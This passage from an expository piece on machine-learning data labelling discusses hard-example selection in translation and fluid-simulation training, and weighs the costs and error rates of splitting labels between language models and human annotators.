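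**Examples that the model gets wrong but can learn.** The results were the opposite in translation. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, Liao and Melero (2026) trained a model to use the exact terms in a glossary. They called an example hard if an earlier version of the model missed at least one required term when translating without the glossary. They trained a separate model on each of several mixtures, all with about 76,000 terminology examples.

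| Hard examples in the terminology data | Required terms translated correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| A quarter | 86.7% |
| Half | 86.4% |
| Random sample | 88.6% |
| All | 89.9% |

The model learns nothing about using a glossary from an easy example, because it would have chosen the right term anyway. To answer a hard one, the model has to look the term up, and the right answer is in the prompt. These hard examples differ from a question about an unreadable sign, because any model that can copy a word can learn from them.

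Choosing hard examples beat a random sample by only 1.3 points, because the collection already contained many hard examples. That comparison is a better guide to the money that choosing could save than the 11-point difference between no hard examples and all hard ones. Liao and Melero also saved no labelling, since all the examples had translations before the selection began. Their method would be more valuable for a collection in which hard examples are rare.

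**A few hard examples among many easy ones.** In simulations of physical systems, the label is the output of a slow conventional program, and harder cases take longer to compute. Choudhary, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Generating Multi-Difficulty PDE Data for Few-Shot Neural PDE Solvers*, trained networks to predict how fluid flows around obstacles. They made the flows harder by adding obstacles or raising the Reynolds number, which is higher for faster and more turbulent flows. They tested the networks only on hard flows.

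In the main experiments on mixtures, each network trained on 800 simulations. With 10% hard simulations and 90% easier ones, the networks got most of the benefit of training on hard ones alone. Beyond about 25%, additional hard simulations made little difference. In one case, generating the mixture took 8.9 times less computing than generating only hard simulations. Replacing 90% of the data can reduce computing by at most a factor of ten, so each easier simulation must have taken only about 1.4% as much computing as a hard one. Few labelling projects have such a large difference in price between easy and hard labels. If easy labels cost 10 cents and hard ones 15 cents, the same mixture would save only 30%.

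Choudhary and colleagues started with 200 hard simulations and added as many as 3,200 others. For the same amount of computing, adding simulations of medium difficulty often reduced error more than adding a larger number of easy ones. When the hard flows combined several obstacles with a high Reynolds number, adding too many easier simulations increased the error. With enough computing, hard simulations alone gave the lowest error. The researchers set the difficulty themselves, so these results don't show how well a network could find the hard cases.

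### Dividing labels between models and people

Language models have made ordinary labels cheap. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) puts the cost of a ChatGPT label at less than 0.3 cents, about a twentieth of the price on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Hakimi and colleagues paid 8.3 cents per human label and about 0.1 cents per GPT-5.2 label.

Many teams therefore let a language model label everything and ask people to check only the labels it is least sure of. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to combine model and human labeling, and cites earlier savings of 50 to 96%. The difficulty is deciding how sure the model must be for its label to go unchecked.

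Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, set that limit from data. Their system has two thresholds on an uncertainty score. A fast model labels the examples below the first threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those between the two, and people label the rest. To set the thresholds, the system

1. draws a random sample and has people label some or all of it;
2. calculates, for many pairs of thresholds, how often the resulting labels would have been wrong;
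3. adds a safety margin to each error rate, because the sample is limited;
4. picks the cheapest pair whose error rate, including the margin, is within the limit the team has set.

If people label all m examples in the sample, the error rate with its margin is approximately

e + 1.645 · √(e(1 − e) / m)

where e is the error rate in the sample. This gives 95% confidence. Suppose the team will accept 5% errors and one pair of thresholds gives 3% in the sample. With 500 labels the upper estimate is 4.3%, so the pair is acceptable. With 100 labels it is 5.8%, and the team would have to send more examples to people.

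On 500 competition maths problems, with two small Qwen models, this cost 78.5% less than having experts label everything and kept errors below 5%. The calculation assumes that every human label is correct, which is reasonable for maths problems with an answer key but not for photographs that people mislabel a third of the time.

An invented example shows how human errors change the result. A language model labels 10,000 items for $10, 2,000 of them with low confidence. It mislabels 40% of the low-confidence items and 3% of the rest, while people mislabel 10% and 2%. A human label costs 15 cents for a low-confidence item and 10 cents on average across the whole set. The team also pays people to label 500 random items, which it uses to set the confidence threshold.

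| Who labels | Cost | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| People label everything | $1,000 | 360 (3.6%) |
| Model labels 8,000, people label the doubtful 2,000 | $360 | 440 (4.4%) |
| Model labels everything | $10 | 1,040 (10.4%) |

Dividing the work between people and the model cuts the cost of labeling by 64% and adds less than one percentage point to the error rate. Nearly half of the remaining errors are people's mistakes on doubtful items, which Zeng and colleagues' method wouldn't count. Most of the rest are the model's confident errors, including any that other models share. The random sample shows how common these confident errors are, but includes only a few of them.

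Machine labelling also makes it harder for active learning to save money. It cuts the cost of labelling 10,000 random examples from $1,000 to $360. Active learning would still need 6,000 examples, and it picks hard ones, which the language model is also more likely to label with low confidence. If half of them got low-confidence labels, people would have to label those 3,000 at 15 cents each, for a total of $450 plus computing costs.

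*Double Triangle Annotation* cites evidence that annotators who see a language model's suggestion tend to accept it and become more confident, but don't work faster. A team that shows annotators the model's label may therefore pay the full price of a human label for one that is only partly independent of the model. The paper's own method shows people two conflicting answers instead of one.

Hakimi and colleagues tested whether choosing which examples to label is still worthwhile when machine labels are this cheap. They trained classifiers on up to 530 comments selected by four active learning methods, and found no reliable advantage over random selection. Those 530 human labels cost $44, while GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of about 26,000 comments for $28, plus $6 for an earlier filtering step. Classifiers trained on the GPT-5.2 labels did better than ones trained on 3,800 human labels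 that cost $316.

The result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 labels a comment better than people do, because the machine-labelled training set was 6.5 times as large and each human training label came from only one person. The result also depended on asking the model the same two questions the annotators had answered, first whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration and then whether it was hostile. The researchers still had to pay people to label the 1,200 comments used to tune and test the classifiers, with three or six people labelling each one.
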